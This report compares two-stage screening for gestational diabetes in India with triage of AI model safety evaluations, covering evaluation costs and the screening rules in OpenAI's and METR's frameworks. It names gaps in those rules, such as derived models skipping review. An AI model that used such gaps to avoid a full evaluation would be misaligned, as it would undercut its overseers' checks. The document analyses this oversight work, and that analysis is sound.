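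Adding a confirmatory test at the present cut-off of 140 would clear the 21 women whom DIPSI wrongly flagged, but it would not find the 60 cases that DIPSI missed. To find 71 of the 83 cases, the clinic would have to lower the cut-off to 100 and give the full test to more than half of the women. This would cost only about 11% less than giving everyone the full test, because the clinic would also have to pay for 1,031 DIPSI tests. At a cut-off of 90, the two-step procedure would cost more than using the full test alone and would still miss six cases.

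The trade-off is this poor because the DIPSI reading doesn't clearly separate women with the disease from women without it. Its C statistic was 0.768, which means that a randomly chosen woman with the disease has a higher reading than a randomly chosen woman without it about 77% of the time. A useless test would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

Each further reduction in the cut-off also finds fewer cases per full test. Lowering the cut-off from 140 to 130 finds 11 more cases and requires 59 more full tests, or about five per case. Lowering it from 110 to 100 also finds 11 more cases but requires 209 more full tests, or 19 per case. Testing women at random would take about 12 tests per case. So a woman with a reading between 100 and 110 was less likely to have the disease than the average woman in the study, and a clinic would test her only because it wanted to miss very few cases.

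### When women don't return

The table assumes that every flagged woman comes back. At the study's return rate of 78.5%, triage with a cut-off of 100 would find 67% of the cases (0.855 × 0.785), while inviting everyone to the full test would find 78.5%.

The return rate may be higher after a positive screening result. If it were 92%, triage would find as many cases as inviting everyone did, with 45% fewer invitations. But 92% may be optimistic for ordinary clinics, because health workers in the earlier Indian field trials often lost track of women who had screened positive.

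The case for a second step also depends on which estimate of DIPSI's sensitivity is right. If the one-step test finds 27.7% of cases, as in Tamil Nadu, triage at 100 mg/dL finds more as long as at least about a third of the flagged women return. If it finds 79%, the pooled estimate against WHO 1999, adding a confirmatory visit at the present cut-off with a 78.5% return rate would reduce this to 62%. The visit would spare some healthy women a diagnosis, but it would also miss about a fifth of the cases DIPSI had found.

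### Fasting glucose as the first stage

Another option is to use the first blood sample of the full test to decide whether to continue. The woman fasts, a health worker measures her glucose, and a low reading ends the test before she drinks the glucose solution. Under the IADPSG criteria, a fasting reading of 92 mg/dL or more is enough for a diagnosis, so only women whose readings fall between the low cutoff and 92 need the rest of the test.

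Beunen, Neys and colleagues, in *Fasting plasma glucose level to guide the need for an OGTT*, tested this on 1,843 women from the same Belgian cohort, 231 of whom had gestational diabetes. They recommend clearing women whose fasting reading is below 78 mg/dL. This rule missed 44 of the 231 cases (19.0%). After the fasting reading, 958 of the 1,843 women would have needed the rest of the test, so the rule avoided 48.0% of full tests. That 48.0% includes 75 women whom the fasting reading diagnosed immediately. The paper's own figure is 52.2%, which also counts women who joined the study but never took the full test.

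The reported negative predictive value of 97.3% is for the whole procedure, so it also counts healthy women whom the full test cleared later. Of the 810 women cleared by the fasting reading alone, 94.6% were healthy, compared with 87.5% of all the women.

The results are sensitive to small changes in the cut-off. Lowering it from 78 to 77 mg/dL would have reduced the number of missed cases from 44 to 29 but required 118 more full tests. At 70, the rule would have missed only four cases, but 89% of the women would have needed the full test.

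These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the fasting reading came from the full test and so they don't account for changes in a woman's glucose between two visits. The method doesn't help clinics whose main difficulty is getting women to fast, and it may not work in India. Beunen and colleagues cite studies, mostly in Asian populations, that found sensitivities of 24% to 75% at higher cut-offs, and they note that fasting glucose tends to be lower in those populations. In the United Arab Emirates, where many more cases had a raised fasting reading, using a cut-off of 80 mg/dL avoided about half of the full tests with a sensitivity of about 95%.

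The next table compares these first-stage tests with DIPSI. All the figures use the IADPSG criteria.

| First-stage test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Full tests avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g challenge, 130 mg/dL (Belgium) | 72.4% | 70.2% | 65.1% |
| DIPSI, 110 mg/dL (Tamil Nadu) | 65.1% | 69.0% | 65.5% |
| 50 g challenge with risk factors (Belgium) | 82.9% | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Fasting glucose, 78 mg/dL (Belgium) | 81.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
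| DIPSI, 100 mg/dL (Tamil Nadu) | 78.3% | 47.5% | 44.9% |

With a lower cut-off, DIPSI is only a little worse than the Belgian tests. Its C statistic against these criteria was 0.728, compared with 0.76 for fasting glucose and, for the 50 g challenge, 0.82 in the morning and 0.74 in the afternoon. The populations differ, so small gaps mean little, but the comparison suggests that DIPSI missed 77% of the IADPSG cases in Tamil Nadu largely because its cut-off is so high. The 50 g challenge also misses most cases if doctors use it to diagnose with a high cut-off. At 184 mg/dL, its specificity was 99.1%, but it found only 7.9% of the Belgian cases.

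Other cheap blood tests have the same weakness. HbA1c measures average glucose over the preceding weeks and requires neither fasting nor a glucose drink. In one group of 340 women described in *Approaches to screening for hyperglycaemia in pregnant women*, it had a sensitivity of 93% against the IADPSG criteria, but only by flagging 204 of the women.

### Numerical targets for triage tests

Tuberculosis programmes have specified the requirements for a first-stage test more fully than obstetrics has. Giving everyone at risk a molecular test would cost too much, so programmes need a cheap way to choose who gets one. *A Transcriptional Signature for Active TB* says this first test needs near-perfect sensitivity, especially when a missed case would do great harm, but only moderate specificity.

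In 2014 WHO set accuracy targets for a tuberculosis triage test. *Evaluation of the Xpert MTB Host Response assay* gives the minimum as 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and *Blood transcriptional biomarkers for active pulmonary tuberculosis in a high-burden setting* gives the optimum as 95% and 80%. Modelling studies cited in *C-reactive protein-based tuberculosis triage testing* estimated that a test meeting the minimum could reduce unnecessary confirmatory testing by 40% to 60%. About a decade later, no triage test met both the accuracy targets and the practical ones, such as ease of use.

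WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) replaced these targets and changed the term "triage" to "screening". It describes three kinds of test.

| Target | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimum sensitivity / specificity | Maximum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 triage test | 90% / 70% | 95% / 80% | – |
| 2025, single screening test | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% | $3 |
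| 2025, one of two screening tests in sequence | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% | $2 |
| 2025, high-specificity test | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% | $2 |

*The 2025 prices are for tests at the minimum standard. The optimum price for all three is $1 or less.*

WHO derived its minimum and optimum standards from goals for the whole procedure. The procedure should find at least 60% of tuberculosis cases, and about 5% of the people sent for the diagnostic test should have the disease. The minimum standards are for populations where 1% of people have tuberculosis, and the optimum standards are for populations where 0.25% do. WHO lowered the 60% requirement to 50% for the high-specificity test, which it intends for places that existing tests can't reach.

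The required specificity for a single test rose because countries now want to screen populations where tuberculosis is rarer. When cases are few, false positives lead to nearly all the confirmatory tests. In WHO's model, no hypothetical test, alone or in a sequence of two, could meet the requirements at a base rate of 0.1%.

Each step in a screening procedure misses some of the cases that reach it, as WHO's example shows. Of 1,000 people, 10 have tuberculosis. A single screening test at the minimum standard refers about 200 people for diagnostic testing, including nine of the 10 cases, and the diagnostic test finds eight. Adding a second screening test in sequence cuts the number referred to about 125, but the share of cases still in the process falls from 90% after the first screen to 72% after the second and 60% after diagnosis. The second screen therefore saves about 75 diagnostic tests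 and misses two more of the 10 cases. Even with confirmation, some false alarms remain, since the single-screen procedure diagnoses tuberculosis in about 12 people, only eight of whom have it.

These targets are for an infectious disease that can kill, so they may be stricter than gestational diabetes requires. With the Carpenter-Coustan criteria, the pooled figures for the 50 g challenge meet the 2014 minimum at 130 and 135 mg/dL but not at 140. The results from Belgium and Cameroon fall short at either cut-off. In Tamil Nadu, DIPSI fell short at every cut-off. Its sensitivity exceeded 90% only at 90 mg/dL, where its specificity was 22.6%.

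## What does a missed case cost in pregnancy, and when is a weaker test still worth using?

How sensitive a first test needs to be depends partly on how much harm a missed case does. In pregnancy, that harm varies widely. Untreated gestational diabetes may contribute to a stillbirth, but a woman whose glucose is barely above the cut-off may come to little harm if the clinic misses her.

### What untreated diabetes does

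High glucose in the mother's blood gives the fetus more nutrients than it needs, so it tends to grow too large. A large baby's shoulders are more likely to get stuck during birth, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. According to WHO, the newborn can also have low blood glucose and seizures, and the child has higher risks of obesity, type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease later in life.

Treating gestational diabetes helps, at least when the disease is pronounced. *A large trial of screening for gestational diabetes mellitus* (Doust, Glasziou and d'Emden, 2022) cites two randomised trials in which treatment clearly benefited women diagnosed by a two-step procedure.

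The most worrying evidence is about stillbirth. *Approaches to screening for hyperglycaemia in pregnant women* describes a case-control study of women with risk factors for gestational diabetes. Those who did not have the fasting test had a 44% greater risk of stillbirth. Women with raised fasting glucose but no diagnosis had a fourfold greater risk, while women who were tested and treated had no increase. These are only associations, and women who miss a test may also miss other care.

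### Risk rises gradually with glucose

HAPO, the study behind the IADPSG criteria, found no glucose level at which the risk jumps, so some missed cases, probably many, are much less serious than others. The study gave the fasting test to 25,505 women at 15 centres in nine countries. The women and their doctors learned the results only if the fasting reading was above 105 mg/dL or the two-hour reading was above 200, so milder cases went untreated.

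According to HealthDay, the odds of having a baby in the heaviest tenth rose 38% with each 6.9 mg/dL increase in fasting glucose. By that estimate, a woman with a fasting reading of 93 mg/dL has only about 10% higher odds of a large baby than a woman at 91. Under the IADPSG criteria, only the woman at 93 has gestational diabetes.

Small errors in a test mostly change the results of women close to the cut-off, so many of the cases it misses will be mild. In the Italian records that Corrado and colleagues analysed, the fasting and one-hour readings of the women whom a two-hour reading missed averaged slightly below the IADPSG cut-offs. Most of these women had probably exceeded only one cut-off, and only slightly.

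HAPO showed which women were at higher risk, but not which of them would benefit from treatment. *Pragmatic trials can address diagnostic controversies* (Raymond, Long and Darsaut, 2022) criticises the IADPSG for setting its criteria without a new trial. Its experts had argued that the two earlier trials proved that treatment worked, but those trials had used higher cut-offs.

### Two trials of wider diagnosis

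Two large trials later tested whether diagnosing milder cases improves outcomes. In *A Pragmatic, Randomized Clinical Trial of Gestational Diabetes Screening* (2021), Hillier, Pedula and colleagues randomly assigned 23,792 women in two American health systems to the one-step fasting test or the two-step procedure, which used 100 g of glucose in its second step.

Crowther, Samuel and colleagues (2022), in *Lower versus Higher Glycemic Criteria for Diagnosis of Gestational Diabetes*, gave 4,061 women in New Zealand the same fasting test and randomly assigned the cut-offs used for diagnosis. Half of the women were judged by the IADPSG criteria and half by New Zealand's higher cut-offs, 99 mg/dL before the glucose drink or 162 mg/dL two hours after it. The women, their caregivers and the researchers didn't know which criteria applied to whom.

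| | US, one-step | US, two-step | New Zealand, lower cut-offs | New Zealand, higher cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with gestational diabetes | 16.5% | 8.5% | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| Large baby | 8.9% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Death, birth injury or shoulder dystocia | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Pre-eclampsia | 13.6% | 13.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Caesarean section | 24.0% | 24.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |

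*The American pre-eclampsia figures include other high blood pressure that began in pregnancy, and the American caesarean figures count only first caesareans.*

In both trials, the broader criteria led to about twice as many diagnoses or more, but no significant improvement in these outcomes. In New Zealand, the lower cut-offs also led to more induced labours, medication and appointments.

The American result is harder to interpret because only 66% of the women in the one-step group took the test they were assigned, compared with 92% in the two-step group. Many of the others took the two-step test instead, which made the groups more alike and would have hidden part of any real benefit. Hillier and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to women who took their assigned test but resembled those who hadn't. The results barely changed, but the correction can only account for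 differences the researchers recorded.

Doust and colleagues think the switching probably didn't bias the trial. They accept that the trial can't rule out a small difference, but they think one is unlikely to matter clinically. They also point to the harms of a wider diagnosis, such as restricted diets, worry and more invasive births.

### The mild cases in New Zealand

The New Zealand trial also allows a direct test of whether missing a mild case does almost no harm, as these results might suggest. It can compare the women whose readings fell between the two sets of cut-offs. Those assigned to the lower cut-offs were diagnosed and treated, while those assigned to the higher ones were told they were healthy. Crowther and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance.

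| Outcome in women between the cut-offs | Diagnosed and treated (195 women) | Not diagnosed (178 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Large baby | 12 (6.2%) | 32 (18.0%) |
| Pre-eclampsia | 1 (0.5%) | 10 (5.6%) |
| Serious harm to the baby | 1 (0.5%) | 7 (3.9%) |
| Baby treated for low blood glucose | 53 (27.2%) | 16 (9.0%) |
| Labour induced | 111 (56.9%) | 54 (30.3%) |
| Mother given glucose-lowering drugs | 124 (63.6%) | 4 (2.3%) |

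At these rates, missing 100 mild cases would lead to about 12 more large babies, five more cases of pre-eclampsia and three more babies with serious harm. It would also avoid about 27 induced labours and spare about 61 women medication. There were very few serious events, so these estimates are rough.

The benefit to these women didn't show up in the whole group because a difference among the other women cancelled out almost all of it. The other women were either above both sets of cut-offs or below both, so they received the same care in both halves of the trial. Even so, 9.1% of them had large babies in the lower-cut-off group (166 of 1,824), compared with 8.0% in the other (149 of 1,853). This difference is within the range of chance. The true benefit may also be smaller than the subgroup suggests.

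The American trial doesn't rule out a benefit of this size either. The one-step procedure diagnosed an extra 8% of the women. If treatment had reduced large babies among them by 11.8 percentage points, as in the New Zealand subgroup, the rate among all the women would have fallen by 0.9 points, from 9.2% to 8.3%. That is within the trial's confidence interval, which extends down to about 8.0%. A substantial benefit for the women who were missed can therefore look negligible when averaged over everyone screened.

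Treatment may also have differed. In New Zealand, 64% of the treated women in the subgroup took glucose-lowering drugs. In the American trial, 43% of all women diagnosed by the one-step test did, according to Physician's Weekly's *More diagnoses with one-step, but no major change in outcomes*. Berghella, a doctor, told The Hospitalist that outcomes depend on both the test and how aggressively doctors manage the disease after a positive result.

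The harm from missing a mild case may be lower in some other populations. In *Associations between WHO-defined hyperglycemia in pregnancy and adverse outcomes in Malawi*, researchers withheld glucose results from women and their clinicians, much as HAPO had. They found only a modestly higher risk in the 12.7% of women above WHO's cut-offs, and birth weight didn't rise steadily with glucose. More than 10% of those women were underweight. *The contribution of maternal glucose to birth weight is smaller in Uganda* also reports a weaker link between glucose and birth weight than in women outside Africa. Indian women might differ again, so the New Zealand figures may not apply to them.

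### The women whom DIPSI misses

No published study seems to have followed the women whom DIPSI misses through to birth. Mohan et al. and Corrado et al. compared the tests without outcome data. Following these women would be difficult because doctors would normally treat a woman whose fasting test was positive. Researchers would have to withhold the results, as HAPO did, or randomly assign clinics to different tests and compare the outcomes of all their patients.

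A fair comparison has to include the women a programme cleared as well as those it diagnosed. Doust and colleagues explain that when a definition expands to include milder cases, the average outcome among diagnosed women improves even if nobody is healthier. A programme that misses many women can likewise report good results for those it finds.

Some of DIPSI's misses are probably harmless. Of the 83 women in Tamil Nadu who had gestational diabetes by the WHO 1999 criteria, 31 were normal by the IADPSG criteria, so their two-hour readings were between 140 and 152 mg/dL. But small errors near the cut-off don't explain all the misses, since 39 of the 83 had a DIPSI reading below 120.

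The harm from missing women whose glucose is high only before they eat is less clear. Seshiah and colleagues argue that these women gain little from treatment, and the American trial partly supports this. Physician's Weekly reports that the fasting reading alone accounted for 39% of the one-step diagnoses, and that half of these women had readings of 92 to 94 mg/dL. Those readings were already below the treatment target of 95. But the women with the fourfold risk of stillbirth had raised fasting glucose and no diagnosis.

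The evidence is better for the 50 g challenge. Doust and colleagues cite a re-analysis of HAPO data from five countries, in which a two-step procedure reduced full tests by 80% and diagnoses by 40%. The women who would no longer have been diagnosed had no increase in complications.

### When a weaker test finds more cases

The best argument for DIPSI is that it can reach women who would never complete a fasting test. *Screening for gestational diabetes, Ahmedabad, India* (Nayak, Gadhavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in that western Indian city that trained 3,582 paramedical staff to test women at routine antenatal sessions.

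Suppose that a share *u* of the women with the disease take the DIPSI test, which has sensitivity *s*, and that a share *v* would complete the fasting test. If the fasting test is always right, DIPSI finds more cases when:

*v* < *u* × *s*

The next table gives the break-even value of *v* for several estimates of DIPSI's sensitivity. The last column is based on 84% of women taking the test, the coverage reported in Hoshangabad.

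| Estimate of DIPSI's sensitivity | Break-even if everyone takes DIPSI | Break-even if 84% take DIPSI |
|---|---|---|
| 27.7% (Tamil Nadu, WHO 1999) | 27.7% | 23.3% |
| 44% (pooled, IADPSG) | 44% | 37.0% |
| 65.1% (Tripathi and colleagues, WHO 1999) | 65.1% | 54.7% |
| 79% (pooled, WHO 1999) | 79% | 66.4% |
| 98.0% (Saxena and colleagues, WHO 1999) | 98.0% | 82.3% |

*DIPSI finds more cases if the share completing the fasting test is below the figure shown.*

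In Tamil Nadu, 78.5% of the women returned for the fasting test, and 75.6% completed it without vomiting. In the American trial, 66% of the women assigned to the one-step fasting test took it. In British routine care, only about half of the women with known risk factors have the fasting test, according to *Approaches to screening for hyperglycaemia in pregnant women*.

At all of these completion rates, DIPSI would find fewer cases than the fasting test if its sensitivity were 27.7%, and more if it were 98%. At the pooled estimates, which test would find more cases depends on the setting and the reference standard.

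Ordinary Indian clinics may do worse than the Tamil Nadu study. *The Challenges and Recommendations for Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Care in India* lists late first appointments and poor awareness of the disease among the obstacles. The women who don't complete the fasting test may also be at higher risk. A British audit found that obese women and those from higher-risk ethnic groups were the least likely to take the test. If women who miss the test are more likely to have the disease, the overall completion rate overstates *v*, the completion rate among women with the disease, and DIPSI compares better than the overall rate suggests.

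A clinic could also give every woman DIPSI and invite those who test negative back for a fasting test. The share of cases found would then be *s* + (1 − *s*) × *v*, assuming that the women DIPSI misses are as likely to return as the others. With the Tamil Nadu figures, this is 84%, compared with 78.5% for the fasting test alone. If only half of the women returned, using both tests would find 64% of cases, compared with 50% for the fasting test alone. The clinic would find more cases but save little money, because it would still have to offer nearly everyone a fasting test.

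Britain turned to weaker tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, when long visits for the fasting test became difficult. Its procedure used blood samples from routine appointments and prioritised specificity over sensitivity, so that clinics could concentrate on the women with the highest glucose. At cut-offs that would flag about 5% of women, the substitute tests had sensitivities of 18% to 42% and specificities of 96% to 98%. DIPSI's sensitivity and specificity in Tamil Nadu were similar. The British procedure was a temporary measure, however, and a negative result did not rule out gestational diabetes.

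In a commentary on the American trial, EBSCO supports the two-step procedure with a principle from bowel cancer screening: "the best test is the one the patient is willing to do".

### Cost-effectiveness in India

The economic evidence supports screening in India but doesn't show that DIPSI is the best way to do it. The systematic review *Economic Evaluations of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Screening* includes an estimate that screening in India costs $1,626 more than no screening for each disability-adjusted life year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death) averted. When the model included care after the birth, screening produced a small net saving.

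In another model in the review, the best strategy depended on how common the disease was. Below a 1% risk, neither screening nor treatment was worth the cost. Between 1% and 4.2%, the best choice was probably a fasting glucose reading followed by the full test, and above 4.2% it was the full test for everyone. Most estimates for India are well above 4.2%, which would favour the full test, although local prices and completion rates could change the result.

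If DIPSI costs 66% less than the fasting test, as Seshiah and colleagues estimate, it costs less per case found only if its sensitivity is above 34%. At a sensitivity of 27.7%, each case found would cost about 23% more than with the fasting test, and at 79% it would cost less than half as much.

### Later chances to find a missed case

A case missed in pregnancy may still be found later, because women return for antenatal care. India repeats the DIPSI test at 24 to 28 weeks, and Britain's pandemic procedure repeated its blood tests at 28 weeks. The British procedure also called for further testing at any stage if a woman had symptoms of diabetes or glucose in her urine, or if an ultrasound scan showed a large fetus or too much amniotic fluid. An AI system cleared by a triage evaluation would be evaluated again only if someone arranged it.

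Even the HAPO researchers, who deliberately withheld results, had a safeguard. *Early emergence of sexual dimorphism in offspring leukocyte telomere length*, a follow-up of the study's Hong Kong participants, describes an extra blood sample at 34 to 37 weeks, after which the researchers would reveal the result if glucose had risen above a set level. *Maternal overweight is not an independent risk factor for increased birth weight* recommends regular glucose measurements for overweight women even after a negative fasting test, because insulin resistance keeps increasing late in pregnancy.

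These later checks work best for women who start antenatal care early and keep attending. In India, a woman who first attends after 28 weeks gets no repeat test. Visible signs can also appear too late to prevent the harm. A scan may show a large fetus only after months of high glucose. Excess growth can be detectable from 20 weeks, before most women have had the standard test.

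## What do full AI evaluations cost, and who already tests cheaply first?

By early 2026, one demanding test of an AI agent could cost almost $10,000, and comparing several models with repeat runs could cost more than $150,000. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have both published procedures that start with cheap automated tests. Under METR's procedure, every positive result leads to a fuller evaluation, as it does with the 50 g glucose challenge. OpenAI's procedure lets the company act on a positive result without confirming it, which is closer to DIPSI.

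### Why full evaluations are expensive

In older tests, a language model answers questions one at a time. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as visiting websites or writing and running code, and the evaluator pays for the model's output at every step. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, lists the costs of some widely used tests.

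| Test | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model, 42 sets of questions | $85–$10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, general assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | One agent, seven AI research tasks of up to eight hours | $140–$840 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions of 24 hours | about $5,500 |
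| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to reproduce | about $9,500 |

*Cost of a single run in US dollars. The HELM figures are fees for commercial models, and the RE-Bench figures cover computing only.*

PaperBench is expensive because the agent has to reproduce each paper from scratch. Each attempt took 12 hours on a graphics processor and cost about $400 in fees for OpenAI's o1 model. A second model then graded the result for about $66.

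The cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. On a test of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 to run and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

These prices are for single runs, which can mislead. On one customer-service test, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed in all eight runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 task attempts with nine models on nine tests, at a total cost of about $40,000. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. Safety evaluators also need repeat runs, because they often want to know whether a model can succeed even once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on an agent that browses the web and runs code, counts a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

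Expert time adds to the cost. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours testing ChatGPT agent on potentially dangerous tasks. Two virologists from SecureBio, an outside organisation, spent about 10 hours trying to get hazardous information from it. For one set of laboratory questions, 19 scientists with PhDs provided the human scores.

The fees for such sessions need not be large. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour when it compared AI agents with human researchers in 2026. At that rate, the seven specialists' time would have cost about $3,000 to $5,000, less than one PaperBench run. Finding the right people is probably harder, since the two virologists had six and ten years of laboratory experience with highly dangerous viruses.

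Human comparisons on longer tasks cost much more. Experts made 71 attempts at the RE-Bench tasks for comparison with AI agents. If each attempt took the full eight hours, the experts' time would cost about $85,000 at METR's rate, at least 100 times the computing cost of testing one agent. Evaluators can reuse these results for later models, but only while the tasks remain difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in its original set took human contractors eight hours or less, so METR has to build new ones as models improve. At the same rate, each human attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $6,000.

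Trials with human participants come closest to measuring some of the dangers directly. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, describes one such trial. People with technical training but no expertise in biology or chemistry carry out safe tasks that require skills relevant to weapons, some with the model's help and some without. The evaluator has to recruit and supervise both groups and supply a laboratory if the tasks need one, and cheaper computing does little to reduce those costs.

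Some assessments also require access that only the developer can give. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment for the assessors, who examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The arrangement also needs rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

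### Who cannot pay

The largest developers can afford these evaluations. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even a $320,000 evaluation would add less than 1%. These developers may have more reason to save time than money. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, that it needs "scalable" evaluations because it now releases models more often.

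Outsiders are more likely to run out of money. Academics, government safety institutes and journalists now hit budget limits before technical ones, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. A single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Testing six models on PaperBench three times each would cost about $170,000. Because many groups could not afford PaperBench, OpenAI built a cheaper version that doesn't run the agent's code. That version still costs about $4,200. Budgets vary among public institutes, though, and Britain's AI Security Institute has paid for experiments with millions of agent steps.

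Small developers have to pay for testing from much smaller budgets. METR wrote its template for such companies, although it defines them by their models' capabilities rather than how much money they have.

For each additional language, evaluators need to translate the test, find speakers who can check the translation and run the test again. OpenAI used a language model to translate one of its tests of expert knowledge, which avoids most of the cost of human translation. This is riskier in less-resourced languages that models know poorly, because a bad translation can make a capable system look incapable.

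Even established evaluators leave models untested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, warns that limited capacity may delay measurements or lead METR to skip a model. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the public website for the $40,000 study, has stopped adding new models while the team works on measuring reliability. Without triage, many systems may therefore get no full evaluation, like the women in India who never complete a fasting test.

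Evaluators could also save money without a triage test. Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for nearly the same runs, then publish only a final score. If they shared the full records, others could analyse them instead of repeating the runs.

### How cheap can the first test be?

Question-based tests can be very cheap. Researchers found that they could cut the computing cost of the HELM benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. Their two-stage procedure, Flash-HELM, tests every model cheaply and then tests the best candidates more thoroughly. It identifies the leading models, which is a different task from finding dangerous ones.

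A hundredfold reduction would lower the cost of the most expensive HELM run from $10,926 to about $109, or 1.1% of the cost of PaperBench. By the formula for two-step testing, a first test at that price saves money if it clears more than about 1% of systems. With DIPSI's cost ratio, it would have to clear more than about 34%. An AI evaluator could therefore use a much lower cut-off. Even if the first test flagged 80% of systems, the two steps together would cost about 19% less than giving every system the full evaluation.

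This advantage mostly disappears if the first test has to involve an agent. The best available method only reduces the cost of agent tests to between 29% and 50% of the full cost, which is about the same as DIPSI's ratio. Tests in which the agent trains other models barely shrink.

### OpenAI's two levels of testing

OpenAI's framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In the first area, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

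The first level of testing consists of "scalable evaluations", automated tests of abilities related to a dangerous capability. For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Before release, OpenAI runs these tests on every model the framework covers. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has reached High or Critical capability and recommend safeguards, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or an outside assessment. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can also recommend no further action.

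The deep dive is therefore optional after either result. OpenAI can act on a positive result immediately, as an Indian clinic acts on a DIPSI reading, or investigate first, and it can end the inquiry after a negative result. The group doesn't have to follow the scores mechanically, because it also considers other evidence, such as how well the tests were designed.

A less formal screen comes before the automated tests. OpenAI's framework applies only to releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. A model that OpenAI has compressed or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. If OpenAI wrongly cleared the original model, it could easily repeat the mistake with models derived from it.

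OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall" (in medical terms, high positive predictive value and high sensitivity). Its framework contains no target or measurement for either, whereas WHO specifies at least 90% sensitivity for a single tuberculosis screening test. OpenAI does promise periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. These could show how many dangerous models the tests miss, but only if OpenAI also ran them on models that had passed.

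OpenAI treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that testing is meant to establish an upper bound. A developer could estimate an upper bound by adding a safety buffer to the measured score, but OpenAI's framework doesn't mention a buffer. Adding one would have the same effect as lowering the cut-off in a screening test.

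The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the "foundation" of its approach and published a second document on compliance with Californian and European rules. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would change. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite had begun because models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds in September, and it doesn't seem to have published a replacement.

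### METR's template

METR's template is closer to a medical screen followed by confirmation. A developer can skip the intensive evaluation only if its model meets three conditions:

- It scores below a set limit on every test of general ability, such as mathematics and programming.
- It scores below a set limit on every cheap test related to a hazard, such as correcting laboratory protocols or finding security flaws.
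- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If the model fails any condition, the developer must run the intensive evaluation. The hazard limits should be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. METR leaves the exact numbers blank but provides reference scores. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 57.4%.

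As with the IADPSG criteria, one high result is enough. This rule increases sensitivity and reduces specificity. If *k* tests make independent errors, and each has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, then for the whole set:

Sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Specificity = *c*^*k*

The template names eight tests as examples. If each flagged only half of the dangerous models and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, all eight together would flag 99.6% of the dangerous models and clear 66% of the harmless ones. In practice, combining the tests would change these rates less, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. All eight could also miss a danger that none of them measures.

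In the intensive evaluation, evaluators look for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do, then try to show that this model can't do them. They have to make a serious attempt to get the model to succeed, including by fine-tuning it and giving it tools. If they still can't rule out the ability, the result counts as positive, even if it is unclear, and the developer must introduce safeguards or stop development and deployment until it has done so.

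The developer repeats the intensive evaluation at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one evaluated. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a model is still below the limits set for the cheap tests, the developer repeats those tests during development and before release.

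METR labels the document an example draft, so it binds only developers who adopt it. Its reference scores are also out of date. Capable models are now so widely available that limits below the early-2024 frontier would probably flag most new general-purpose models. The screen would then save little, although a developer could recover some of the savings by choosing newer tests and limits.

### Early warnings and training compute

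Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert threshold that should give the company time to respond before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The threshold therefore includes a safety margin, as in METR's template. In the first version of the framework, published in 2024, the company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

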